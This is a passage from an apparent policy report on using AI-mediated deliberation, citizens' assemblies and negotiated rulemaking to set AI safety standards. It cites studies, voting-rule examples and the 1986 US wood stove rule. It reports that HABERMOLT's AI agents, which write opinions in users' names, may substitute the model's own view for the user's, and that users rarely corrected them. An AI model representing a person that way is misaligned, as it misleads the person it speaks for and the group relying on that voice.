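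That is a small advantage, since 50% would mean no preference, and the human mediators were amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105. Length affected the ratings, but participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the analysis controlled for it. But the machine took seconds, while people took several minutes. It also used a language model from 2022, and a current one would probably do better.

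A separate group of 155 raters judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

Critiques improved the group statements. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have liked whatever came later, so DeepMind ran another test with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the software wrote some of the new statements without using them. The groups gave higher rankings to the statements written with the critiques.

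### Statements moved towards the minority, people towards the majority

Tessler and colleagues asked 1,692 people in 349 groups how much they agreed with a position before and after discussing it. They measured agreement in a group as the gap between the two sides, so an 80%–20% split scores 60 points. The average score rose by 6 to 9 points. In a group of five, one person changing sides to turn a 3–2 split into 4–1 raises the score by 40 points, so the average gain was equivalent to about one such switch in every five discussions. In one of the three sets of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

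For comparison, 372 other people read and rated each other's opinions without getting a group statement, and their level of agreement did not change. They did not talk to each other either, so the experiment shows that a group statement does more than reading a few opinions, but it doesn't show whether a statement does more than a conversation. Opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, which suggests that having a good statement matters more than who or what wrote it.

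The researchers also checked whether the machine sided with the majority. They used software that converts text into numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line between "yes" and "no" for each question. This measure is rough, as positions on the line had a correlation of only 0.64 with people's own ratings. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, matching its share, and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority is at +1 and the minority at −1, these weights put the initial statement at 0.42 and the revised one at 0.28, which is closer to the minority but still on the majority's side.

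Although the minority gained influence over the wording of the group statements, participants' own opinions tended to shift toward the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26%. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, but people who give in to mild pressure may not notice it.

### A virtual citizens' assembly

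Most participants came from an online platform for paid tasks. To test a more representative group, DeepMind worked with the Sortition Foundation, which recruits people for citizens' assemblies. Together they selected 200 people who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The group met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, this one had no expert witnesses and no phase for establishing facts.

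Agreement within groups rose again, and on some questions most groups moved in the same direction.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is stronger for the first two shifts than for the other three. The researchers found no sign that groups shifted because the machine's statements favored one side. But every group used the machine, so it is hard to know how much people would have shifted if they had thought about the same questions for an hour without it.

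Views on Brexit did not change. This matters for AI safety standards because the factions have usually held their positions for years, as many people in Britain had on Brexit. The participants were also members of the public who did not have to carry out the group statement or defend it to an employer. By contrast, a developer's policy director who endorses a statement on outside testing may be committing the company to months of delay, and a campaigner who endorses a weak one has to explain it to supporters.

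Tessler, Evans and colleagues say it is an open question whether participants would act in good faith when the political stakes are real. The system assumes that people write what they think, but participants who use it repeatedly may learn to manipulate it, possibly by exaggerating. Revised statements give the minority more weight than its share, so someone who mildly dislikes a draft could gain by criticizing it as strongly as a committed opponent would.

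### How three people can overrule two

Chooi and colleagues object to using the Schulze rule to find common ground, because it lets a slight majority override everyone else. Suppose three employees of AI developers and two campaigners rank six statements about testing new models, with 1 as the best.

| Statement | Each employee's rank | Each campaigner's rank |
|---|---|---|
| A. Developers decide whether to test | 1 | 6 |
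| B. Developers must test and publish a summary | 2 | 5 |
| C. Developers must test, and an outside body checks the results | 3 | 4 |
| D. An outside body runs the tests | 4 | 3 |
| E. An outside body runs the tests and can delay release | 5 | 2 |
| F. An outside body runs the tests and can forbid release | 6 | 1 |

Statement A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins under the Schulze rule even though both campaigners rank it last. If one employee adopted the campaigners' ranking, F would win instead, but it would not be common ground either.

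Chooi and colleagues' alternative is the proportional veto core, the same test they proposed in place of Polis's groups. In exact terms, a coalition T, out of n participants, can block a statement if all its members prefer some set of other statements, S, and

share of all statements in S > 1 − |T|/n + ε

where |T| is the number of people in the coalition and ε is a small allowance for error, here zero. The two campaigners are 40% of the group, so they can block anything to which they both prefer more than 60% of the six statements, meaning at least four. That rules out A and B. The three employees need to prefer more than 40%, or at least three, and can block D, E and F. Only C is left.

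A simple way to find it is for each person in turn to cross out the remaining statement they like least. The employees cross out F, E and D, and the campaigners cross out A and B, leaving C whatever order they go in. If one employee changed sides, the result would move one step, from C to D, instead of jumping from A to F.

Ignoring copies can make the problem with the Schulze rule worse. Chooi and colleagues imagine a language model that writes 100 statements, of which 99 are neutral and one insults a minority. If people regard the neutral statements as interchangeable, the Schulze rule in effect treats them as a single option, and the insulting statement wins if slightly more than half the voters prefer it. With the veto, any group larger than 1% of the participants could block the insulting statement.

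### How much the voting rule matters in practice

On average, the revised statements in Tessler and colleagues' study gave minorities extra weight, but Chooi and colleagues argue that this does not guarantee it to a particular minority in a particular discussion.

Their own simulations suggest that the Schulze rule usually does fairly well. A language model played 100 voters with different backgrounds and ranked 100 statements on each of six topics. Each voting rule worked from only 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers then calculated the smallest ε at which nobody could block the chosen statement, so zero is the best possible score. On abortion, a veto-based rule averaged 0.001, the Schulze rule 0.011 and a randomly chosen statement 0.061. Picking the statement with the most first choices scored 0.087, worse than choosing at random.

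The objection therefore applies more strongly to the outcomes the Schulze rule allows than to those it usually produces. But a rights campaigner deciding whether to join a process in which most participants are developers has good reason to care about the worst case.

A language model that writes a group statement without a vote may be a bigger danger. When the simulated voters were all conservatives, a model that read 20 of their statements on abortion and wrote a common one scored 0.23, worse than random choice (0.18) and the veto-based rule (0.001). Chooi and colleagues had expected models to struggle with groups that lean strongly one way, because companies train the models to suit the general population. A panel of catastrophic-risk researchers would be such a group. The Habermas Machine's simulated election should help if at least one of the 16 candidate statements suits the group.

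DeepMind could replace the Schulze rule without rebuilding the rest of the system. In an earlier version, its researchers tried a rule that considered only the least satisfied participant. The choice of rule matters more if the method is used with larger groups. Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, then combining the tables in clusters of ten, and then combining the clusters. If simple majorities decided at each level, a faction could win with six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, which is 216 people out of 1,000. Random seating makes that unlikely, but a faction that could choose its seats might manage it.

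### Several statements instead of one

Generative social choice, developed by Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues, uses a language model to write a short list of statements instead of a single shared one. The list represents groups of participants in proportion to their size. With 100 participants and a list of five, 20 people with similar views would be entitled to roughly one statement. The 15 campaigners in the imaginary panel of 100 might need a list of seven to be guaranteed one.

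This protects minorities differently from the veto, which lets a minority keep the statements it most dislikes from representing the whole group. A place on the list gets a minority's own view into the result but doesn't let it remove anyone else's. Chooi and colleagues, including Gölz and another of the method's inventors, point out that no single statement on such a list has to be common ground.

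A regulator could use the list to learn what the factions want before drafting a standard, but could not adopt the list itself as the standard, because one statement might allow a release that another forbids.

### Consensus and deliberation

Some philosophers doubt that a system built to maximise agreement is deliberating at all. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement an AI "generator of consensus" produces. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation organised around consensus. In Habermas's theory, some consensus is a precondition for the right kind of discussion, and participants must be able to contest how others represent them.

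The difference matters because people can endorse a statement for very different reasons. A developer might accept outside testing after hearing a campaigner explain what happened to a tenant whom a scoring system rejected. The developer might also accept it because the model wrote a phrase vague enough to suit them both, and the machine's training rewards both outcomes equally.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, raised the related objection that participants write opinions and evaluate statements in private, while the software does everything in between. Participants also did not choose the questions. A language model generated 10,000 from 175 examples, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Participants can critique the group statement, but they cannot ask each other what they meant or offer each other counterexamples.

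Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers decided in advance that consensus was the goal, because they treated convergence as evidence that deliberation had worked. The objection is partly fair. DeepMind trained the system to write statements that people would endorse, not to change their minds, and the shift in opinions was a separate finding. But the researchers presented that shift as a benefit, and their measure would show no progress in a group whose members came to understand their disagreement better but didn't change sides.

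Tessler, Evans and colleagues replied to this kind of concern in 2026 by defining common ground more broadly, to include anything participants accept for the purposes of the discussion, even if they do not deeply believe it. A statement could therefore record both what the group agrees on and what it still disagrees about, and serve as the agenda for a later vote or negotiation. This is close to Dryzek and Niemeyer's meta-consensus. Zaghouani suggests requiring a line in every statement that names the unresolved conflicts of values, and a procedure for challenging any clause that misrepresents someone.

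The reply answers the objection that the machine must hide disagreement, but not the objection about reasons, since participants would still not argue with each other. It also makes a high endorsement rate less informative, because a statement that commits nobody to anything can win wide support here, as it can on Polis. The developers warn that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce bland statements with little substance.

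The company that runs the mediator may also have a conflict of interest. Palomo Hernández argues that Google benefits if the public sees AI as helpful, because people then demand less regulation. The conflict would be more direct in a negotiation over AI safety standards, since Google would have to follow the result. Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept that all parties would have to agree beforehand to the use of AI, but leave open who should train and operate it.

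### AI representatives

The Habermas Machine still needs people to write, read and vote. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) described a public website on which AI agents do this for them. An agent interviews its user and saves notes on their views. It regularly checks for new discussions and joins one if it judges its notes sufficient. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the group statements and can add one of its own. The site picks the winner by the Schulze rule and recalculates the result whenever a statement is added or a ranking changes. Each agent represents a particular person, who can correct it, unlike language models that stand in for a whole panel of experts.

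By the time of the study, the site's 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Opinions that agents wrote on their own resembled each other more than those written after an interview on the topic. Average similarity was 0.75 compared with 0.65, where 1 means identical, although only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The model's own view of the topic may have replaced the user's, in which case agreement among the agents would be weak evidence of agreement among their users.

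Users could have corrected this but rarely did. Of 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, only 8 revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the site had to send weekly emails to get people to look at all. A trade association or charity with staff to check its agent would have an advantage over individuals who never open the emails.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using opinions from ten discussions. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the participants and, on a scale from 1 to 5, how ready it was to be put into practice. A score of 2 meant a direction without specifics, and 4 meant a commitment that named who must do what. The site's own method produced the most representative statements, but they scored only 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other for readiness. Asking a single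 model to read all the opinions and be specific raised those scores to 3.9 and 2.9 but made the statements less representative. A threshold for releasing an AI model would need to score at least 4, because a developer cannot comply with a threshold that doesn't specify a number.

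## Citizens deliberating on rules for AI

In 2026 California and Snohomish County, a politically mixed county north of Seattle, each asked residents to recommend rules for AI. Both processes included live discussion, unlike Polis and the Habermas Machine. Neither California nor the county asked for a numerical threshold for AI models, and the themes with the most support don't include one.

### Two experiments from 2023

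Three years earlier, in Collective Constitutional AI, the AI company Anthropic and a nonprofit called the Collective Intelligence Project had used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans for rules that a chatbot should follow. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis identified two opinion groups based on how participants voted on the statements. The researchers took the statements that did well in both groups and rewrote them as a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses during training to judge its own answers. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The results don't show whether Democrats and Republicans agreed, because the groups weren't based on party.

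In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya and colleagues (2023) measured support by party. They wanted guidelines for how an AI assistant should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Participants answered questions in an online dialogue and voted on each other's answers, and software picked out the answers with support across groups. GPT-4 turned these points of agreement into policy clauses. Experts and members of the public then revised the draft, and a final vote followed. Each run took about two weeks and cost about $10,000, with more than 1,500 participants.

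Overall support for the three sets of guidelines was between 75% and 81%. It was at least 70% in every group the researchers checked, by age, gender, religion, race, education and party. Because support held across these groups and the final vote was on the actual wording, this is better evidence of agreement than a high score for a single statement.

But the groups were not the factions that argue over AI safety standards. Even if 50,000 Americans worked for frontier developers, a random sample of 1,000 adults would have only about a one-in-five chance of including any of them. Processes of this kind can show that the public agrees across party lines, but not that developers, catastrophic-risk researchers and rights campaigners do, because hardly any of those people take part.

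### California's statewide consultation

Engaged California is a state programme for online and live discussion of public policy, modelled on Taiwan's. Its first pilot, after the Los Angeles fires of 2025, led to 19 recommendations on recovery. A second collected more than 2,500 ideas from state employees. On 7 May 2026 the state opened the programme to every resident for the first time, with AI as the subject (Governor's office, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026).

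In the first stage, anyone could sign up, answer questions about AI in their work and its effect on the economy, and suggest what the government should do. This stage ran until 2 July, according to the programme's page *Impact of AI on work* (2026). In the second stage, a smaller group discussed the suggestions in live forums. The governor's office wanted this group to reflect the state's workforce.

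The programme has 2,706 participants according to its website, or about one Californian in 14,000. A good random sample of that size would be more than enough to measure opinion, but these participants chose themselves. If half of Californians are worried about AI, and worried people are twice as likely to sign up, two thirds of the participants will be worried. If the live forums draw on those participants, about two thirds of their members will be worried too, even if the organisers match them to the workforce by age and occupation.

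Governor Gavin Newsom announced the findings on 13 October. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the three themes with the strongest support were holding AI companies accountable for the harm they do, limiting the effects of AI's demand for resources on people and the environment, and deciding where and how people can use AI safely. None of the three is specifically about jobs, although the questionnaire was about work. One participant wanted transparency around data centres, another wanted developers to test models for bias before releasing them, and a third wanted the government to force companies to "open up their black box".

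Newsroom America gave no percentages for the themes and no breakdown by party, so its account cannot show whether people in different parties supported the same themes. The ranking also depends on how the state sorted the comments. If 300 people want companies to pay for harm from deepfakes and another 300 want them to pay for lost jobs, a category called "accountability" could have 600 supporters, although each proposal has only 300. Government Technology reported that a team of state researchers, data scientists and analysts would analyze the comments and compile the findings in a public report. Outsiders would need the comments themselves to test whether sorting them differently changes the ranking.

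A survey by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already found some of this agreement without any deliberation. Among 1,601 adults in California, the partisan divide over safety guardrails was small. Respondents wanted the government to require companies to test their most advanced systems and provide a detailed plan for preventing harm. They also wanted the industry to help write the guidelines. Democrats were more inclined than Republicans to put safety ahead of innovation, but a majority of all respondents favored doing so. Deliberation would have added most by going further, for example to who should do the testing and what should happen to a model that fails. But the three winning themes are less specific than what the respondents had already accepted.

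An executive order of 21 May directed California's departments and agencies to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable", according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. This is a stronger obligation than Taiwan's cabinet had to vTaiwan, but the agencies themselves judge what is practicable.

Much more specific proposals came out five weeks after the citizens' report. They would create enforceable safety standards and independent oversight, let the state shut down dangerous models in an emergency, and ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that state agencies and independent experts developed these proposals under a separate executive order from September. The citizens' call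 for accountability is compatible with the proposals and may help Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, defend them in the legislature, but it would also be compatible with a much weaker law.

### Forty residents, or twenty-nine

Snohomish County used a civic assembly, in which a small group chosen by lot spends several days on one question. After two local news organisations showed that some governments in Washington State were using AI without clear policies, the county asked residents how it should use AI in its own services. This question was narrower than California's and concerned the county more as a customer of AI companies than as their regulator.

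The assembly met over three weekends in May and June 2026. Members discussed their shared values, heard from experts and compared policy approaches before settling on recommendations, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like*. The experts covered the technology, its uses in government, and ethical and environmental questions, often in small groups.

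The organisers say 40 people took part, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) and Sanford (2026), in *The Newsfeed*, both report 29. Perhaps 40 began and 29 stayed to the end. If so, more than a quarter left, and the group that voted may have been less representative than the group the organisers selected.

Members approved 35 of more than 50 proposals "with strong consensus", according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. More than 15 failed, so members were not approving everything. New America does not give the percentage a proposal needed to pass, which affects how much cross-party support approval shows. Suppose 24 of 40 members lean toward one party and 16 toward the other, and all 24 support a proposal. Under a two-thirds rule, it needs 27 votes, so three people from the smaller side are enough. Under an 80% rule, it needs 32 votes, so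 eight people from the smaller side, or half, must support it. Only the 80% rule comes close to requiring cross-group endorsement, and even then a proposal could pass with the other half of the smaller side opposed.

KNKX listed transparency, accountability, privacy, environmental impacts and human oversight among the themes of the 35 recommendations. In July, members of the county council said they would consider adopting the recommendations into law.

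### Principles, procedures and numbers

A principle names a goal, while a procedure names something that somebody must do. Most of the proposals from these processes are principles.

| Process | Proposal or theme | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | A chatbot should give balanced information | Principle |
| Engaged California | AI companies should answer for harm they cause | Principle |
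| Engaged California | Developers should test for bias before release (one participant) | Procedure |
| Snohomish County | Human oversight of the county's AI | Principle |

Konya and colleagues' guidelines lie between principles and procedures because they describe how an assistant should behave in particular situations. None of the four processes is known to have set a numerical threshold for an AI model.

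The proposal for bias testing, for example, leaves much to decide. A regulator would need to choose a test, perhaps one that gives a hiring model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. It would then need to set a pass mark, such as a difference of no more than one percentage point in how often the model recommends an interview. A developer and a rights campaigner might both vote for bias testing and then argue at length over the pass mark.

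Nobody asked these participants to agree on numbers, so this doesn't show that ordinary people can't. In 2020 France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, with 150 members chosen by lot, proposed lowering the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h, a numerical threshold with obvious drawbacks for millions of drivers. Speed limits are easier to judge than AI thresholds in one respect, though, since everyone on the convention knew what driving at 110 km/h was like.

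### A global assembly to set the pace

The most ambitious proposal is for a citizens' assembly on how fast companies should develop AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, the former digital minister of Taiwan, argued that the assembly should represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

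On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress at the frontier, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang pointed out that the race continued anyway. Each American company fears its rivals, and the United States and China fear each other. The fear between the two countries worsens the race between the companies, because "if we slow down, China wins" is the main argument that American companies and officials use against binding regulation.

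Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and goes after a hare only for fear that someone else will.

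Invented numbers make the difference clearer. These are one company's payoffs:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

The company does better by matching its rival, whether the rival slows down or races. Let p be the chance that the rival slows down. The company can expect 4p from slowing down and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so slowing down is the better choice if p is more than 2/3.

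Trust becomes harder to maintain as the number of companies grows. Suppose there are five, and a single one that races spoils the result for the rest. If a company is 90% confident that each of the other four will slow down, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or 66%, which is just too low to make slowing down the better choice. At 95% confidence in each, the chance is 81%, which is high enough. A modest increase in trust can therefore change every company's decision without any threat of punishment.

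Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies and governments need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires a way for each side to verify what the others are doing, and a witness whom all of them believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which would provide some of the verification. But the companies engage those evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company would have reason to doubt the findings, and a rival government would have even more reason. Citizens from around the world, with no stake in any company, are supposed to provide the credibility that the evaluators lack.

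The argument depends on the table's value of 3 for a lead over rivals. If a company or government values that lead at 5, it should race whatever the others do, and the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang answer that the lead would be temporary and the race might ruin everyone, including the leader. People who expect AI to spread gradually, as a normal technology, have less reason to accept that, as do officials who think a lead of a few months could become permanent. An assembly could reassure players who already want to slow down together, but it would first have to persuade the others to want this too, and the factions disagree about whether they should.

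### Whether citizens know enough

OpenAI's own specialists took most of a month to decide whether Astra had crossed the company's threshold for cyber capability. An assembly of 40 residents probably could not have done it in three weekends. Its members would have trouble telling a weak evaluation from a strong one, and a newer model might make the answer obsolete before they had learned enough.

The usual reply is to divide the work. Experts estimate what a model can do and how likely it is to cause harm, and citizens decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear the burden of reducing it. A malware expert has no special authority on whether better software justifies a one-in-a-million annual chance of a thousand deaths. Juries divide the work similarly, since a juror can weigh a forensic scientist's evidence without being able to repeat the test. The assembly could also set its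 risk threshold in advance and leave evaluators to apply it to each new model, so it would not have to meet before every release.

Members of a citizens' assembly have time to consider what a stricter threshold would cost and who would pay, which people who answer an opinion poll usually haven't had to do. Polls could collect views on acceptable risk more cheaply, but Frazier (2026), introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, argued that they give only broad indicators of how the public might judge different proposals.

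Dividing the work is less helpful when the experts disagree. If one puts the annual risk from a model at 1% and another at 0.001%, citizens who have settled on a limit of 0.1% still don't know whether the developer may release it. They must decide whom to believe, the job they are least equipped to do. They could require the developer to prove that the risk is below the limit, or take the higher estimate as a precaution. Citizens can reasonably make either choice about the burden of proof, but a developer who trusts the lower estimate will say that the assembly has in effect decided the technical question too.

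### Who briefs the citizens

Whoever chooses the experts who teach an assembly about AI can steer the assembly. The problem is worse for frontier AI than for most subjects, because many of the people who know the most about the newest models work for the companies that built them. A panel of company engineers and a panel of catastrophic-risk researchers could each tell the truth and still leave the same 40 residents with very different impressions.

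Organisers influence deliberation before any expert speaks. California gave participants a civility pledge and a state-written glossary of AI terms, and it framed the questionnaire around work. In Snohomish County, FIDE North America was to both advise on the assembly's design and evaluate the assembly, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*. This arrangement saves money and keeps expertise in one place, but it makes evaluation awkward if a problem stems from FIDE's own advice.

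Some of these risks have fairly simple remedies. Each faction could nominate some of the witnesses and question those of the others, and the organisers could publish everything the members read. A California bill, AB 2103, would let Engaged California accept money from outside organisations but bar those funders from helping to choose topics or taking part in the deliberation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Such a rule would matter a great deal if an AI company were paying, but it would not stop that company from supplying the only engineer who understands a particular model.

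A global assembly would need briefings that people in both Washington and Beijing accept as fair. Its members would also have to be able to criticise their own governments without fear when they went home. If they couldn't, other governments would discount what they said, and the assembly would not be the credible witness that Landemore and Tang have in mind.

### Advice that nobody has to take

Leighninger (2026), in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy*, looked back on more than three decades of deliberative processes in the United States and elsewhere. Technically excellent processes often produced thoughtful recommendations that "quietly go nowhere", while more modest ones sometimes affected policy. Better facilitation and sampling therefore do not guarantee influence.

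The AI companies' own experiments support this. OpenAI funded the work of Konya and colleagues through a grant programme. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that participation in the programme was purely advisory and had no connection to OpenAI's main release decisions. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's constitution but kept using its own constitution for its products. It later added one principle from the project, on accessibility for people with disabilities, to the constitution for Claude 3, a real change but an easy one for the company to accept.

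Numerical proposals may be especially vulnerable because they leave a government less room for interpretation. President Emmanuel Macron initially accepted most of the French convention's 149 proposals in principle, but he rejected three outright, including the 110 km/h speed limit.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposed a set of "Democracy Levels", milestones that help an organisation or its critics judge how democratic its decisions about AI are. A company that only asks for advice should score lower on any such scale than one that has to follow it. AB 2103 would take a small step towards binding advice by requiring California to report publicly each year on what happened to the previous year's recommendations, though officials could still ignore them.

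Landemore and Tang's proposal is less exposed to this objection than the others. In a stag hunt, the assembly doesn't need the power to punish anyone, because the players prefer to cooperate and only need to know that the rest will. The assembly's lack of legal force would matter much more if one player preferred to race.

*AI and Democratic Publics*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, raises a different objection. It names Landemore as a leading advocate of choosing citizens by lot to deliberate, but argues that researchers should pay more attention to enduring publics, and how they shape collective behaviour, than to assemblies that meet for a limited time. In California, groups such as the Secure AI Project and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside auditing of AI, publicly urged the state to act on the November recommendations. These groups will still be active when Becerra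 takes office in January, while the residents who joined the live forums have no organisation of their own to send to the hearings.

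## Negotiated rulemaking: interested parties bargaining over US technical standards

Negotiated rulemaking relies on organised interests rather than ordinary residents. A US federal agency brings together the organisations with the most at stake, including the companies it regulates and the groups that want stricter rules, and asks them to draft a rule with its staff. Some committees have had to agree on numerical limits, including one that in 1986 set limits on how much smoke a new wood stove may give off.

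### How the procedure works

An agency normally drafts a rule, publishes it, collects written comments and issues a final version, which people can challenge in court. The lawyer Philip Harter (1982) proposed that the affected parties negotiate the draft first. A few agencies tried this, and Congress endorsed it in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking*, the negotiators weigh their priorities and make trade-offs until they have a draft they can all accept.

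The policy scholar Cary Coglianese (1997) set out the Act's steps in *Assessing Consensus*. The head of the agency first judges whether the subject is suitable. It should involve a limited number of identifiable interests, whose representatives will probably negotiate in good faith and reach consensus within a fixed time. The agency then publishes a list of those interests and their proposed representatives, and anyone left out has 30 days to comment or apply for a seat on the negotiating committee. The committee normally has no more than 25 members, including someone from the agency, and meets in public. A neutral facilitator approved by the committee can run the meetings.

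Consensus means that every member concurs, unless they all agree to a lower threshold. This is stricter than the ISO definition, since any member can block the draft. If the committee reaches consensus, the agency usually publishes the text as its own proposal and collects comments as usual. The agency still makes the final decision, and courts give a negotiated rule no extra deference.

### Why stove makers wanted a rule

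The wood stove talks took place before the Act but worked in much the same way. After oil prices rose in the 1970s, Americans bought seven to eight million wood stoves in a decade. In 1984 New York State and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to regulate a class of often carcinogenic compounds whose main source was wood smoke. The settlement required the EPA to propose a standard by January 1987 and issue it a year later.

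David Doniger (1987), the NRDC's negotiator, explained in *Negotiated Rulemaking at EPA* why the others joined the negotiation. Oregon and Colorado had already set inconsistent standards, and more states were threatening to set their own. Many stove makers were small companies that could not afford separate tests for each state. The states said they would accept a good federal standard but would act on their own if it was bad or never came. The NRDC wanted to take part in a process that usually consisted of technical exchanges between the EPA and the industry.

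The committee included the EPA, the NRDC, the Wood Heating Alliance (the industry's trade association), the Consumer Federation of America, state officials, test laboratories and makers of catalytic combustors, which burn off some of the smoke. The EPA hired Harter as the neutral convenor. The committee met six times between March and August 1986.

### What to measure, and how

Before arguing about the limit, the committee had to choose whether to measure smoke in grams per hour, per kilogram of wood or per unit of heat. Oregon and Colorado wanted grams per hour, which fitted their plans for reducing pollution. The trade association objected that this unit would favour small stoves, but the committee eventually adopted it.

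A stove's emissions also vary with how fast it burns, so the test averages results from several burn rates, and the committee had to decide how much weight to give each. The same catalytic stove that scored 3 grams an hour under Oregon's weights scored about 4.1 under the national weights the committee adopted.

The industry wanted a cheap test method that manufacturers could use in their own workshops while developing new stoves. The EPA insisted on Oregon's more expensive method because the proposed limits were based on data from it. The committee made Oregon's the reference method and let laboratories use the cheaper one if they could show its results were equivalent.

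### What the two sides traded

The trade association cared about timing at least as much as about the limit. Stove makers feared a backlog at the testing laboratories because they work to an annual cycle, so a delay of a few months could lose them a year's sales. The committee agreed that if the backlog exceeded six months, a company could get a temporary certificate based on its own test data. If a laboratory later found that the stove exceeded the limit by more than 50%, the company would lose the certificate within 72 hours.

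Manufacturers also wanted to be present when laboratories tested their stoves. The other side agreed, provided that a surcharge on testing paid for random checks later. The NRDC did not want those checks to depend on the EPA's budget.

The association made its last offer on the limits for 1990 only after settling most of this. The figures below are in grams per hour and use the national weights.

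| | Catalytic stoves | Other stoves |
|---|---|---|
| Last offer from the NRDC, states and consumer group | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Last offer from the industry | 4.1 | 8.9 |
| Agreed limit | 4.1 | 7.5 |

The industry got its figure for catalytic stoves and gave up most of the difference on other stoves. At the fifth meeting, the industry association had suggested that it might withdraw from the negotiations. The EPA then threatened to write a stricter standard, and a representative of state officials pointed out that several states had standards waiting.

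The talks nearly failed at the last meeting over a much smaller issue, the most smoke that a non-catalytic stove could emit at any single burn rate. The environmental side wanted a limit of 15 grams an hour and the industry wanted 20. The difference probably mattered little to air quality, because each stove also had to meet the limit on average emissions. The two sides settled on 15 at low burn rates and 18 at high ones.

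### What followed

The EPA issued the rule in February 1988, about two years after announcing the talks and almost two months late. Nobody challenged it in court. Every party except the EPA had promised not to if the final rule matched the agreement.

Some people affected by the rule had little say in it. The trade association based its fees on how many stoves a company made, so it relied on large manufacturers for money. The EPA expected many small manufacturers to close. The committee did give companies making fewer than 2,000 stoves a year an extra year for a limited number of uncertified stoves. In a 1987 article on the stove rule, the legal scholar William Funk objected more broadly that such bargaining undermines an agency's search for the public interest.

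A campaigner for cleaner wood heating later wrote in Biodiesel Magazine's *Wood Stoves and Washington Lobbyists* that most of the industry acknowledged that the 1988 rule had saved it from a patchwork of state laws. But the EPA did not replace the rule's limits until 2015. According to Dudley (2014), in *Public Interest Comment on The Environmental Protection Agency's Proposed Rule*, the committee had also exempted boilers and furnaces, which the agency later proposed to regulate.

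The agreement might have aged better with a standard that tightened automatically, which an observer from the White House budget office suggested at the fourth meeting. Each new limit would have been based on the average emissions of the stoves people bought under the previous one. He had given no notice of the idea, and the committee did not adopt it.

### Coglianese's comparison

Supporters promised that negotiation would produce rules faster and keep them out of court. Coglianese checked this against all 67 negotiated rulemakings that federal agencies had announced by the end of 1996. Agencies had abandoned 13 of them and not yet finished 19. The other 35 had led to final rules, 12 of them at the EPA.

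An earlier study found that four negotiated EPA rules took 778 days on average, compared with 1,108 for the agency's more substantial rules overall. Coglianese found an average of 1,013 days for all twelve finished negotiated rules. When he added three unfinished ones, treating them as if the EPA had issued them at the end of 1996, the average rose to 1,129 days, which eliminated the time saving. He also started counting later in the process than the earlier study did, which favoured the negotiated rules by up to four months.

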